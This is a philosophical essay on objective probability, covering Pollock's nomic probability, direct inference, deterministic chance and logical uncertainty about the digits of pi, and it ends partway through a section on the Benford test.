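Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 definition of probability raised a similar problem. Laplace divided the number of favourable cases by the number of all "equally possible" cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, critics reply that possibility doesn't come in degrees, or else that "equally possible" means "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. Pollock doesn't claim that all possible tosses are equally possible, but he needs something to determine how much each kind of toss contributes, and he doubts that anyone could identify the right proportion function without appealing to prob.

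In 1983 the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an account of objective probability should also explain it in terms that people can understand without already having the idea of objective probability, and that otherwise adequate theories had failed to do so. Finite frequentism meets this requirement but gets the destroyed coin wrong, while nomic probability gets the coin right but doesn't meet the requirement.

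Norton also disputes Pollock's notion of possibility. In *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, Norton (2022) holds that we can learn contingent facts only from experience. He accepts two notions of possibility. A proposition is *logically possible* relative to some evidence if it doesn't contradict that evidence, and *empirically possible* if the evidence positively supports it. He understands nomic possibility as a hypothetical or counterfactual version of empirical possibility. Since evidence varies and support comes in degrees, this doesn't give Pollock one definite collection of possible tosses from which to calculate a proportion.

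Counting Norton's empirical possibilities instead would not help Pollock. In one of Norton's examples, a proposition is empirically possible only if its probability is above 0.001. Each exact sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/1,024, just under the threshold, so none of the 1,024 sequences is empirically possible, even though one of them has to occur. Norton can accept this, because the threshold is optional and he rejects possible-worlds semantics. But it shows that his possibilities are unsuitable for taking proportions, and in this example one needs probabilities to find out what is possible.

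Pollock's physically possible worlds are easier to defend than Norton's criticism suggests. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, mostly sides with Norton but distinguishes Norton's empirical possibility from the usual notion of physical possibility, which requires only consistency with a theory's laws. An empty world is consistent with the laws of most physical theories, but no evidence could support the claim that the world is empty, because evidence consists of facts about things that exist. Gyenis concludes that the usual notion is a special case of Norton's *logical* possibility, with the laws taking the place of the evidence. So Norton should be able to accept that some descriptions of worlds are consistent with the laws and others are not.

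This still doesn't determine any proportions. Gyenis gives the example of someone whose partner is asleep in bed. According to quantum mechanics, there is an extremely small probability that the partner will be levitating above the bed two seconds later. Worlds in which this happens are physically possible, and by Pollock's assumption there are infinitely many of them. The empty world makes no difference here, because it contains no sleepers. For nomic probability to agree with quantum mechanics, levitating sleepers must make up almost none of the possible sleepers. Consistency with the laws doesn't ensure this, since worlds with and without levitating sleepers are both consistent with them. Choosing ρ to match the probabilities in quantum mechanics would be circular, because Pollock introduced the proportion to explain what a probability in a law means.

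The definition also requires the true laws, not our current theories. Gyenis notes that, strictly speaking, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics contradict each other. No world is compatible with both, so using both theories would leave Pollock with no physically possible worlds. By his rules every proportion in an empty set is 1, so every nomic probability would be 1.

Pollock would probably appeal to the interdefinability of ρ and prob, since we can learn the values of prob by induction even if we don't know the laws. This doesn't answer Eells, because someone who lacks the idea of probability can't get it from ρ or prob. Pollock could fairly reply that Eells asks for too much. Physicists measured masses long before anyone could define mass in other terms, and an account of how people learn and use a quantity may be all the analysis it needs.

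I think this reply is fairly good for coins, where more tosses can correct a bad estimate, but it is much weaker for the teaspoons and umbrellas. Pollock allows induction only for projectible properties, those that support generalizing from samples. He argues that most properties are not projectible, and that joining two projectible ones with "or" may produce one that isn't. So induction cannot settle every value of ρ. For the others, it's unclear whether there is any correct proportion to find.

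### Herman and his doctor

Pollock was critical of credences as an account of probability. In his 1990 book he acknowledged a common opinion that subjective probability had "carried the day", but he thought this judgment premature and wrote that the notion of subjective probability contained "deep incoherencies". Whether or not he was right, credences and nomic probabilities are different quantities, as his example of Herman, the adult male of Slavic descent, shows.

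The doctor's credence is about Herman, whereas the nomic probability is about men of Slavic descent. Suppose the nomic probability is 0.3. If the doctor then learns that both of Herman's parents are lactose intolerant, she becomes more confident that he is too, but the proportion of physically possible men of Slavic descent who are lactose intolerant is still 0.3. Another doctor who hasn't heard about the parents can reasonably have a lower credence about Herman, but if the two doctors disagree about the nomic probability, at least one of them is wrong. A doctor can also have a credence about the nomic probability, such as being 90% confident that it lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

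It is less clear that the laws of nature could fix the value at 0.3. Adults can digest milk easily if they carry certain gene variants, and how widely those variants spread among Slavic people depended on history. The laws allow histories in which nearly all Slavic men can drink milk and others in which hardly any can. A survey measures the proportion in our history, so it may be evidence about a narrower property, such as being an adult male of Slavic descent in a population with a past like ours. The doctor wants this narrower figure anyway, but the nomic probability of lactose intolerance among Slavic men in general may be quite different from the number in the survey.

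### Direct inference

The doctor needs a theory of direct inference to get from the indefinite probability to a definite one. Pollock credits Hans Reichenbach with pioneering this theory in 1949. Reichenbach's basic idea was to find the narrowest reference property that Herman is known to have and for which the probability is known, and to use the same number as the probability for Herman. Insurers set their rates in roughly this way.

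Suppose the doctor knows these probabilities of lactose intolerance:

| Reference property | Probability |
|---|---|
| Adult male | 0.2 |
| Adult male of Slavic descent | 0.3 |
| Adult male of Slavic descent with two lactose-intolerant parents | 0.7 |

If she knows only Herman's age, sex and descent, she should use 0.3, because 0.2 ignores his descent. Once she learns about his parents, she should use 0.7.

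She also knows his name and his shoe size, and nobody has surveyed Slavic men called Herman who wear size 43 shoes. She may ignore these details because of a rule Pollock calls *nonclassical direct inference*. Under this rule, if prob(A/B) is r and nothing suggests otherwise, one should expect prob(A/B&C) to be r as well. In his example, a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland has a probability of 0.07 of having an accident within a year. Learning that the driver's girlfriend is called Martha gives no reason to change this figure. Pollock shows that, with one slight qualification, the rule is equivalent to assuming that properties are statistically independent when there is no evidence to the contrary. He had found that many people accept the assumption of independence but balk at the rule.

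Reichenbach's idea gives no answer when Herman has two relevant properties and neither is narrower than the other. Suppose the doctor has not yet heard about his parents, but knows that he gets stomach pains after drinking milk. Among adult males with such pains, the probability of lactose intolerance is 0.6. His descent points to 0.3 and his pains point to 0.6, and nobody has studied Slavic men with these pains. Pollock's later work includes a formula for such cases. If r and s are the two probabilities, and a is the probability in a wider group that includes both kinds of men, the expected value is

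$$Y(r,s:a)=\frac{rs(1-a)}{a(1-r-s)+rs}.$$

With r = 0.3, s = 0.6 and a = 0.2, this is 0.144/0.2, or 0.72. It is higher than both 0.3 and 0.6 because each property raises the probability above the 0.2 for adult males in general. The same value follows if descent and stomach pains are independent among men who are lactose intolerant and among men who are not. If the doctor later found a survey of Slavic men with these pains, she should use its figure instead.

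Pollock defines the definite probability itself as a proportion too, this time of worlds. Let K be the conjunction of everything the doctor is warranted in believing, which includes whatever she would be justified in believing if she could do all the relevant reasoning. The definite probability of a proposition P is then

$$\text{PROB}(P)=\rho(\mathbf{P},\mathbf{K}),$$

the proportion of physically possible worlds in which K is true that also make P true. Nobody can estimate this by sampling, because it concerns one man in one doctor's state of information. Direct inference provides the estimate.

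Pollock calls the result a "mixed physical/epistemic probability". It is epistemic because K changes when the doctor learns something, and physical because ρ doesn't depend on what she believes. He contrasts this with Rudolf Carnap's logical probability, which has a similar form but uses a ρ that Carnap took logic to specify. Pollock holds that the correct ρ is a contingent fact that people discover through statistical induction. PROB also differs from the doctor's credence. After a run of lactose-intolerant patients, she may feel 90% sure about Herman, but if she knows only his age, sex and descent, the definite probability is still 0.3.

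### General and single-case probabilities

Ismael uses "general" and "single-case" for roughly what Pollock calls indefinite and definite probabilities. The general probability that a roll of two fair dice comes up double six is 1/36. It is conditional on the kind of roll and doesn't change over time. The single-case probability that a particular roll comes up double six is unconditional and may change over time. To estimate it from general probabilities, one has to decide which of them to use, such as the probability of a double six for fair dice, for rolls that immediately follow another double six, or for rolls made with crossed fingers. This is the *reference class problem*, and the doctor faces it whenever she chooses a survey.

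Ismael distinguishes three views of how the two kinds of probability are related:

- Both are basic, and neither can be reduced to the other.
- General probabilities are definable in terms of single-case ones.
- Single-case probabilities are definable in terms of general ones.

If general and single-case probabilities are both basic, it is puzzling that they agree so well. For instance, 1/36 is also the right number for an ordinary roll of these dice. Defining general probabilities from single-case ones would presumably mean averaging over cases. For a coin that nobody ever tosses, all the cases would be merely possible, so the average would need weights, and choosing them raises the same difficulty as choosing ρ. Pollock takes the third view, that single-case probabilities derive from general ones, as Ismael does for chance. Ismael calls Pollock's 1990 book an early precursor of later arguments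 by David Albert and Barry Loewer for objective probabilities in statistical mechanics.

The distinction also makes some of the disagreement between objective and subjective accounts of probability look less direct. Ismael complains that philosophers often compare accounts of general and single-case probability as if they were rival accounts of one thing. She holds that general probabilities affect what someone should believe only through single-case ones. So a nomic probability of 0.3 for Slavic men and a credence of 0.7 about Herman don't conflict.

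Pollock's single-case, or definite, probabilities differ from chances in Ismael's sense. The chance that the destroyed coin landed heads is now 0 or 1, because the toss is in the past. The definite probability is still 0.5 for someone who knows only that the coin was fair, and 1 for someone who saw it land heads.

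## Determinism, necessity and probabilities of 0 or 1

A physical theory is deterministic if its laws, together with the complete state of the universe at one time, fix the state at every other time. Newton's mechanics is the usual example. Many philosophers have thought that such a theory leaves no room for objective probabilities, because anyone who knew the laws and the complete state could work out everything that will happen. Karl Popper concluded that determinists have to treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

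In *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009), Ismael argues that a deterministic theory is close to useless without objective probabilities. Physicists represent each possible state of a system as a point in *phase space*, which has a dimension for every quantity that can vary independently. A possible history is a path, or *trajectory*, through this space. If the laws are deterministic, at most one trajectory passes through each point. But even a very precise measurement narrows the universe's state only to a region of phase space, not a single point, and typically infinitely many trajectories lead out of that region.

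The laws determine only which of these trajectories are possible. They allow a comet to destroy the apparatus mid-experiment, and they allow all the air in the laboratory to collect in one corner. Experimenters ignore these possibilities because they are improbable. In doing so they rely, usually without mentioning it, on a *measure*, which assigns sizes to regions of phase space and so determines what share of the possible trajectories lead to each result. They also need the measure to test the theory. If two quantities that a theory treats as unconnected keep rising and falling together, that is evidence against the theory, even though the theory allows such coincidences.

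The laws do not determine the measure. Ismael illustrates the general problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally common, half of the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. If all face areas up to 4 cm² are equally common, only a quarter do. We cannot tell by logic which assumption is right, because that depends on how the factory makes its cubes.

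Ismael's basic quantity is the probability that a random pick from the B's is an A. It has the same form as Pollock's prob(A/B), and her measure plays much the same role as his proportion function. She holds that the right measure depends on how systems are actually distributed over phase space, and that observed frequencies are only evidence for it. This makes the measure empirical, but doesn't fully explain why one measure is correct when the frequencies are unrepresentative.

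### Melting ice

Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, makes a similar case from statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles. He uses a formulation by David Albert with three parts:

- Newton's laws of motion.
- The claim that the universe began in a special state of low entropy, which roughly means a highly ordered one.
- A uniform probability distribution over the exact states that the universe could have been in at that time.

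The third part is needed because Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Some exact states of an ice cube in warm water evolve into a larger ice cube in warmer water. Nobody sees this happen because such states are extremely improbable under the distribution. Loewer thinks this probability cannot just be someone's degree of belief, because a person's ignorance about the particles has nothing to do with why the ice melts. His conclusion conflicts with the view that determinism excludes objective probabilities, and he calls this conflict the "paradox of deterministic probabilities".

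Loewer's solution adapts David Lewis's account of laws. Lewis held that the laws are the generalizations that follow from the best true description of the world, the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. He allowed these descriptions to include probabilities, and judged them partly by how probable they make the actual history. Loewer argues that a distribution over starting conditions can belong to the best description too, since it adds one short statement and explains a great deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* points out, a perfect specification of the actual starting state would be more accurate but much more complex.

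Ismael agrees that the probabilities belong in the theory alongside the laws, but thinks this is true of every theory, not only statistical mechanics. She also doubts that anyone could objectively measure how well a theory fits the evidence without already having such probabilities. Loewer mentions another worry, that a pattern found throughout the universe seems to need an explanation, while laws are supposed to provide explanations.

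### Chances of 0 and 1

Lewis himself thought that a deterministic world contains no chances except 0 and 1. One can see why from his principle connecting chance with rational belief, which Nolan (2016), in *Chance and Necessity*, states in roughly this form:

$$\text{Ch}_t(A)=C(A/H_t T).$$

The left side is the chance of A at time t. The right side is the credence that a perfectly rational agent would have in A given the complete history of the world up to t ($H_t$) and the true theory of how chances work in that world (T). If T includes deterministic laws, then $H_t$ and T together entail either that A happens or that it doesn't. The agent's credence must then be 1 or 0, so the chance must be too.

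Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1. Emery's *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism* describes an argument for this view that uses the connection between chance and possibility. In a deterministic world, it is already settled at any time whether an event will happen, so if only what can still happen has a chance above 0, every chance is 0 or 1. Emery replies that this argument relies either on an unpopular view about the nature of time or on considerations that would remove chance from our theories altogether. Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) argues that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws even in deterministic worlds, and that the probabilities in those laws do everything we expect of chances. McCoy's *No Chances in a Deterministic World* (2019) disagrees, and holds that statistical mechanics poses no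 difficulty for those who reject deterministic chance.

Even if deterministic chances exist, it doesn't follow that a coin's chance of heads is 1/2. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* notes that someone could accept such chances and still put the chance of heads at 2/3. Nomic probability is unaffected if deterministic chances don't exist, because it relates two properties. The probability of heads among coin tosses can be 1/2 even if each toss has a chance of 0 or 1.

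### Why about half of all tosses land heads

A simplified coin toss shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin starts heads up, spins end over end, and lands flat in someone's palm half a second later without bouncing. Only the rate of spin varies between throws. At r turns per second the coin makes r/2 turns, and it lands heads if r/2 is within a quarter of a whole number. So it lands heads if r is within 0.5 of an even number and tails if r is within 0.5 of an odd one. For example, it lands heads at 40 turns per second, tails at 41, and heads at 42.

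Suppose the thrower can only keep the rate between 30 and 50. The share of heads then depends very little on how the rates are spread over this range:

| Spread of spin rates from 30 to 50 | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| All rates equally common | 0.500 |
| All rotational energies equally common | 0.500 |
| Most common at 35, falling in a straight line to 0 at each end | 0.497 |

The energy of rotation is proportional to the square of the rate, so the first two rows differ in the same way as the two assumptions about the cubes. Switching assumptions changed the answer for the cubes from 1/2 to 1/4, but it makes no difference for the coin. The bands for heads and tails are narrow and alternate, so any smooth distribution gives neighbouring bands nearly equal probability. Mathematicians call this reasoning the method of arbitrary functions.

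This partly answers the complaint that nothing makes 0.5 the correct proportion for a coin. Any proportion function that spreads the possible tosses smoothly over the spin rates gives about 0.5, so nobody has to identify exactly the right one. But the laws don't guarantee a smooth spread. They allow throws whose rates all fall within 0.4 of an even number, and these would all land heads. If a machine kept the rate between 39 and 40.5, with all rates in that range equally common, two thirds of the tosses would land heads.

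### The argument for computations

A coin that landed heads could have started with a slightly different spin and landed tails. Specifying both a program and its input leaves nothing comparable to vary. The input is a finite string of symbols, which we can write down exactly, whereas we can measure a rate of spin only to within some margin. Ismael herself says that the measure isn't needed when someone knows enough for the laws to leave only one possibility.

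Pollock's definition therefore leads to the following argument:

1. The nomic probability prob(F/G) is a proportion over the physically possible G's.
2. G specifies the program and its input.
3. Every correct run of that program on that input gives the same output.
4. So if F is a property of the output, prob(F/G) is 0 or 1.

Let G be the property of being a correct run of a program that calculates the trillionth decimal digit of pi, and let F be the property of outputting an even digit. If the trillionth digit is even, all physically possible G's are F, so the proportion of G's that are F is 1 by the rules for ρ. If it is odd, all physically possible G's output an odd digit, so the proportion that do so is 1, and by the addition rule the proportion that are F is 0.

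An exception is a calculation so long that the laws of physics don't allow anything to finish it. It has no physically possible correct runs, and Pollock's rules make every proportion in an empty set 1, so the probability of an even digit and the probability of an odd digit are both 1. This doesn't affect the trillionth digit, because computers have already calculated it.

The argument also applies outside computing. If G specified the exact spin of a coin and everything else that affects how it lands, prob(heads/G) would also be 0 or 1. But people normally describe coin tosses loosely and programs exactly, so one can avoid the conclusion by using a looser G, which changes premise 2. One can also count runs that go wrong, which makes premise 3 irrelevant, or reject premise 1 by allowing probabilities for outcomes that couldn't happen.

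### Machines that can fail

Premise 3 is about correct runs, but physical computers sometimes malfunction. Let G now be the property of being a run on a computer of a certain build, loaded with a given program and input. Some physically possible G runs include faults, such as a stray particle changing a stored number, so the probability that the output is even can be strictly between 0 and 1.

But people who assign 1/2 to an unknown digit usually mean something other than this probability. Suppose the calculation takes $10^{18}$ steps, each of which independently has a probability of $10^{-20}$ of going wrong, and that a faulty run prints an even digit with probability 1/2. The probability of a run with no faults is then about 0.99. The probability that the machine prints an even digit is about 0.995 if the correct digit is even and about 0.005 if it is odd. Someone who knows the fault probabilities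 but not the correct digit can't tell which of these two values is right.

The probability of an even output would be close to 1/2 only if the machine were very unreliable. If it averaged ten faults per run, only about one run in 22,000 would be free of faults. On the same assumption, the probability would then be almost exactly 1/2, but the output would have almost nothing to do with pi.

It therefore matters whether a claim is about a device or about a function. A function doesn't happen at a time, cannot break down, and has the same values in every possible world, whereas a run of a program is a physical event. If a fault occurs halfway through a run, we can describe the machine either as running the program badly or as no longer running it. On the second description, premise 3 is true by definition. Engineers who want to know how reliable a machine is need the first. But the claim that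 the trillionth digit of pi is even isn't about any machine, and would be true or false even if nobody had ever built a computer.

### Chances for impossible outcomes

Salmon (2019), in *Impossible Odds*, argues against premise 1 by claiming that an impossible outcome can have a positive chance. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 11 of which have prime numbers. Suppose tape covers all the numbers. The ball lands in a pocket, and someone points to the tape on that pocket and asks for the chance that the number underneath is prime. The answer seems to be 11/38. If the number is 26, though, "that number is prime" is a claim about 26, and 26 isn't prime in any possible world.

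Salmon's argument relies on a rule he calls Monotonicity, that a logical consequence of a sentence has at least as great a chance as the sentence. "The number on which the ball has landed is prime" has a chance of 11/38. Together with "that number is the number on which the ball has landed", it entails "that number is prime". So "that number is prime" also has a positive chance, provided that the two premises have a positive chance of being true together.

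He gives other examples that don't involve arithmetic. Even if a female zygote could not have been male, a fertility clinic that doesn't yet know its sex would put the chance that it is male at about one half.

Nolan reaches a related conclusion by imagining a thousand nitrogen-17 atoms, each with a probability of a little over 0.5 of decaying within five seconds. He names whichever atom will decay next "Charlie". Suppose Charlie is atom 17. The chance that atom 17 decays within five seconds is about 0.5, but a rational scientist should be almost certain that Charlie will, since this only requires one of the thousand atoms to decay. Charlie and atom 17 are the same atom, so neither claim could be true without the other. Nolan concludes that necessarily equivalent claims can have different chances.

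Pollock has to disagree, because his definite probabilities are proportions of worlds, and necessarily equivalent claims are true in the same worlds. Salmon says in a note that Pollock tried to derive from the probability calculus that impossible outcomes have no chance of happening. According to Salmon, the derivation assumes that all necessary truths, including those of mathematics, are equivalent to "p or not p", which is close to the point in dispute.

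Nomic probability can account for the roulette case without appealing to impossible outcomes. The number 11/38 is the proportion of primes among the numbers on which a ball can land on a fair wheel of this kind. The wheel allows a range of possible spins, most of which end on a number other than 26. The trillionth digit of pi has no comparable range of possibilities.

Salmon's argument may also not apply to the digit. A few basic axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove the result of any calculation that ends. If the trillionth digit is even, then "the trillionth digit of pi is even" follows logically from these axioms. If the axioms have a chance of 1, then by Monotonicity this sentence does too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the roulette sentence, because the axioms of arithmetic don't determine which number is under the tape.

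For Salmon, the chance of an outcome is roughly the proportion of cases in which it occurs, among those possible for all we know. He distinguishes two senses of "for all we know". In the ordinary sense, the digit could be odd or even until someone works it out. In the stricter sense, a case is possible only if it is logically consistent with what we know, so only the correct parity is possible. He accepts that the same outcome could have a chance above 1/2 in the first sense and 0 in the second.

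One could therefore give an even digit a chance of 1/2 in the first sense, but only by giving up Monotonicity for such claims, and most of Salmon's examples rely on it. Salmon does suggest that impossible outcomes may have a positive chance even without Monotonicity, using the example of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Statistical facts about primes arguably favour the claim that there are only finitely many exceptions, but nobody has proved it. Even if this support counts as a chance, it depends on how far people's reasoning has got, so it is not a proportion of physically possible cases.

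### The places of pi

The remaining option is to choose a wider reference property. One can ask what proportion of the decimal places in some range contain an even digit, rather than asking only about the trillionth digit. Pollock doesn't discuss this case in his account of nomic probability, but his assumptions about proportions imply an answer.

The first ten digits of pi after the decimal point are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. The even ones are in places 2, 6 and 7. Let G be the property of being one of the first ten places, and F the property of being a place with an even digit. Assume that these places exist in every physically possible world. Then each physically possible G is a pair consisting of a world and a number from 1 to 10.

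Let W be the set of physically possible worlds, D the set of the first ten places, and E the set of all places with even digits. E is the same in every world because pi is. The set of physically possible G's is then $W\times D$, and the set of physically possible F's is $W\times E$. By the crossproduct principle,

$$\text{prob}(F/G)=\rho(W\times E,\,W\times D)=\rho(W,W)\cdot\rho(E,D)=1\cdot\frac{3}{10}=0.3.$$

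The value of ρ(W, W) is 1 because every set contains all of its own members, and ρ(E, D) is 3/10 by the rule for finite sets. The projection principle gives the same value for ρ(E, D), since the proportion of even digits among the ten places is 3/10 in each world.

The same reasoning works for any finite range of places, so nomic probability there equals relative frequency, which is also the value a finite frequentist would give. Among the first hundred decimal digits of pi, 51 are even, so the probability is 0.51. Unlike with the coin, other possible worlds add nothing new, because the digits of pi couldn't have been different. For the same reason, the usual objection about single cases doesn't apply in the same way as it does to a coin tossed once, which could have landed differently.

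For all the decimal places of pi together, the derivation reduces the question to what proportion of the places have an even digit. It can't go further, because the set of all places and the set of places with an even digit are both infinite, so counting doesn't determine the proportion. But the places have a natural order, so one could add a rule that the proportion is the limit of the proportion among the first n places as n grows, whenever this limit exists.

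Even with this rule, nobody can yet prove that the answer is 1/2. It would follow if pi is *normal* in base ten, meaning that in the long run every digit appears a tenth of the time, every pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on for longer blocks. (For even digits, the right single-digit frequencies would be enough.) Mathematicians generally expect pi to be normal, but they haven't proved it. Counting billions of digits provides inductive evidence, but the limit depends on the digits nobody has counted.

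Ismael objects to assigning possibilities equal probabilities merely because there is no reason to prefer any of them, since the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In her example, a dinner guest divides the menu into sea bass on quinoa pilaf and everything else. Being equally confident in each would express quite specific information about the menu, not ignorance. The same objection applies to giving even and odd 1/2 each without counting digits. One could instead divide the digits into 0 and everything else, and conclude that the trillionth digit of pi is 0 with probability 1/2. Explaining why 1/10 is better requires something like the frequency of zeros among the digits of pi.

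### One digit under two descriptions

Direct inference might seem to supply the missing probability. A reasoner who knows only that about half of the first trillion digits are even could assign probability 1/2 to the trillionth being even, much as Herman's doctor uses the proportion of men of Slavic descent who are lactose intolerant.

But Pollock's rule for carrying a probability over to a narrower property is only a default, and it fails here because prob(even digit/is the trillionth place) is 0 or 1, by the argument above. The reasoner doesn't know which, but she knows it isn't 1/2, so she also can't use Pollock's default value of 0.5 for unknown probabilities.

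Pollock's definite probabilities don't help either, because "the trillionth digit of pi is even" is true in all physically possible worlds or in none. Its definite probability is therefore 0 or 1 whatever the reasoner's evidence, and an estimate of 1/2 is certain to be wrong.

The cause is Pollock's assumption that properties are the same if they coincide in every physically possible world. The five-trillionth decimal digit of pi is 2. The property of being the five-trillionth decimal digit of pi therefore belongs to the number 2 in every world, and to nothing else. So does the property of being the number 2. By Pollock's assumption these are one property, and

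$$\text{prob}(\text{even}/\text{is the five-trillionth digit of pi})=\text{prob}(\text{even}/\text{is 2})=1.$$

This was already true before anyone had calculated the five-trillionth digit. A person could know that 2 is even without knowing whether that digit was, but the theory has only one property for both, so it can't represent the difference. The same is true of the trillionth digit, so the theory can't express ignorance about it as a probability between 0 and 1.

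One could try to repair this by distinguishing properties more finely. Nolan describes how to do so for credences by counting impossible worlds along with possible ones. The five-trillionth digit of pi could then be 2 in some worlds and 7 in others. But a nomic probability is supposed to be a proportion fixed by the laws of nature, and it is hard to see how a physical law could fix the share of impossible worlds in which that digit is 7. No one could estimate that share from a sample either, because every sample comes from the actual world, where the digit is 2.

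## Credence in the output of a computation not yet run

One way to keep the 1/2 is to treat it as a credence instead of looking for a physical fact behind it. Someone who has neither calculated the trillionth digit of pi nor looked it up can be equally confident that it is even and that it is odd. She knows the definition of pi, so she has only *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows.

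*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program may still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, or she may not have had time to work out what the program does, as when it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Enough thinking would resolve the second uncertainty, but not the first.

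Not knowing which program is running is ordinary uncertainty about the world. If the computer is a black box, many programs may fit the inputs and outputs seen so far, and even someone who instantly saw every consequence of what she knew could not predict the next output. Uncertainty can remain when the program is known. If an ordinary person reads a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem connected with prime numbers) shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols, she may understand every line and still have no idea whether it will find one, even though one of the two outcomes is logically impossible.

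### Why coherence leaves no room for it

According to the standard theory of rational credence, a reasoner's credences should be *coherent*, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the axioms for sentences of a formal language, one axiom is that every logical truth has probability 1.

If A logically implies B, a coherent reasoner must consider B at least as probable as A. If program f outputs x, the basic axioms of arithmetic imply the sentence "f outputs x", so she must be at least as sure of the output as she is of the axioms, even if nobody has ever run f. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, she must be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

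A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms cannot learn anything by proving theorems from them. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. His proof might seem like a reason to be more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. But she would already have given Zhang's theorem probability 1, so the proof could not change any of her other credences.

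The usual argument for coherence is the *Dutch book* argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the reasoner considers individually fair but that together are certain to lose her money. If her credence is 0.6 that the digit is even and also 0.6 that it is odd, she will pay 60 cents for a dollar bet on each and lose 20 cents overall, which does look like a mistake on her part. However, a credence of 0.5 in each also exposes her to a Dutch book, with only one bet. If the digit is even, a bookmaker can sell her a dollar bet on "odd" for 50 cents, and she will lose the 50 cents in every logically possible case. It is much harder to see this as a fault in her reasoning, since, as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that she doesn't.

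### Pollock's objection and Garber's method

Pollock argued from logical omniscience against Bayesian epistemology, which explains rational belief in terms of probabilities that obey the standard calculus. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he made the assumption Salmon attributes to him, that all necessary truths are equivalent to "P or not P", and inferred that they all have probability 1. But people are clearly not justified in believing every necessary truth, so he concluded that these probabilities cannot measure how justified a belief is.

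A Bayesian can reply that the calculus requires certainty only about the logical truths of the language one applies it to, and that this language can be very simple. In a *sentential* language, the smallest units are whole sentences, which one can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Its only logical truths are *tautologies*, the combinations that are true no matter which units are true. "The trillionth digit of pi is even" can be a single unit, and the calculus then allows it any probability.

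Daniel Garber developed this idea in 1983 to deal with the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein found that general relativity explained it. Most people take the oddity to support his theory, though it was not new. The new discovery was that the theory implied it, and a logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as she understood the theory.

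Garber's solution was to include sentences about what implies what as further units. In the case of pi, let A be the axioms of arithmetic and E the sentence that the trillionth digit is even. Let C be the sentence "A implies E", and D the sentence "A implies that E is false". Nothing in the language connects these four letters, so we add the connections as extra conditions:

$$P(E\mid A\text{ and }C)=1,\qquad P(E\mid A\text{ and }D)=0.$$

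If the reasoner is certain of A and certain that exactly one of C and D is true, then P(E) = P(C). She can set both probabilities at 1/2 without violating any axiom. If she then does the calculation and learns that C is true, the ordinary rule for updating on evidence raises P(E) to 1.

This answers the objection as Pollock stated it, but two difficulties remain. The reasoner still has to be certain of every tautology, and some are very hard to recognize. The truth table for a sentence with 40 different units has more than a trillion rows. Pollock acknowledged that tautologies are always warranted. But warrant in his sense covers whatever a person could work out by reasoning, including the correct parity of the trillionth digit, so it doesn't help someone who has not done the reasoning.

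The other difficulty is that nothing in the method favours 1/2 over 0.9 as the value of P(C). Garber's conditions allow uncertainty about the digit but don't determine how uncertain to be. Pollock's theory can't supply the number either, since its definite probability for the digit is also 0 or 1.

### Weaker kinds of coherence

Other writers proposed changing what coherence requires. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950 and suggested a weaker condition for reasoners with limited time. He later wrote about *dynamic* probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. In his main example, chess, the rules and the position settle whether White can force a win, but a player's probability of winning reasonably goes up and down as she works through the possible moves.

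Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the theory of coherent credences, raised the difficulty about pi in 1967. He observed that someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. He wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, but he suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

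In the same year Ian Hacking suggested replacing logical possibility with *personal* possibility. Roughly, a proposition is personally possible for someone if she doesn't know it to be false, and she may not know something that follows from other things she knows. The axioms then apply only to logical relations she is aware of. Someone who knows that every digit is either even or odd, but not both, must give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. She need not give either one probability 1 until she has calculated the digit. On this view a Dutch book reveals a fault only if the reasoner could have foreseen the loss from what she knew.

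Haim Gaifman returned to the question in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. He makes coherence local. At any time, a reasoner considers a limited set of sentences, and her probabilities have to respect the logical connections among them that she can establish with limited deduction. The requirements become stricter as she considers more sentences or reasons for longer.

These proposals allow a credence of 1/2 that the digit is even, but they also allow 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the general problem that relaxing coherence until someone finds a proof leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

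### The Benford test

An obvious candidate is the frequency with which similar claims are true. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turned this idea into a test with a definite answer. It uses a sequence of numbers that grows extraordinarily fast:

- The first is $3^3$, or 27.
- The second is $3^{27}$, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- The third is a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

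Nobody is likely ever to learn the first digit of even the third number in the sequence, and later numbers are larger still. The test asks a program for the probability that the nth number begins with the digit 1, with a time limit too short for calculating the number. To pass, the program must give answers that approach $\log_{10}2$, or about 0.301, as n grows.

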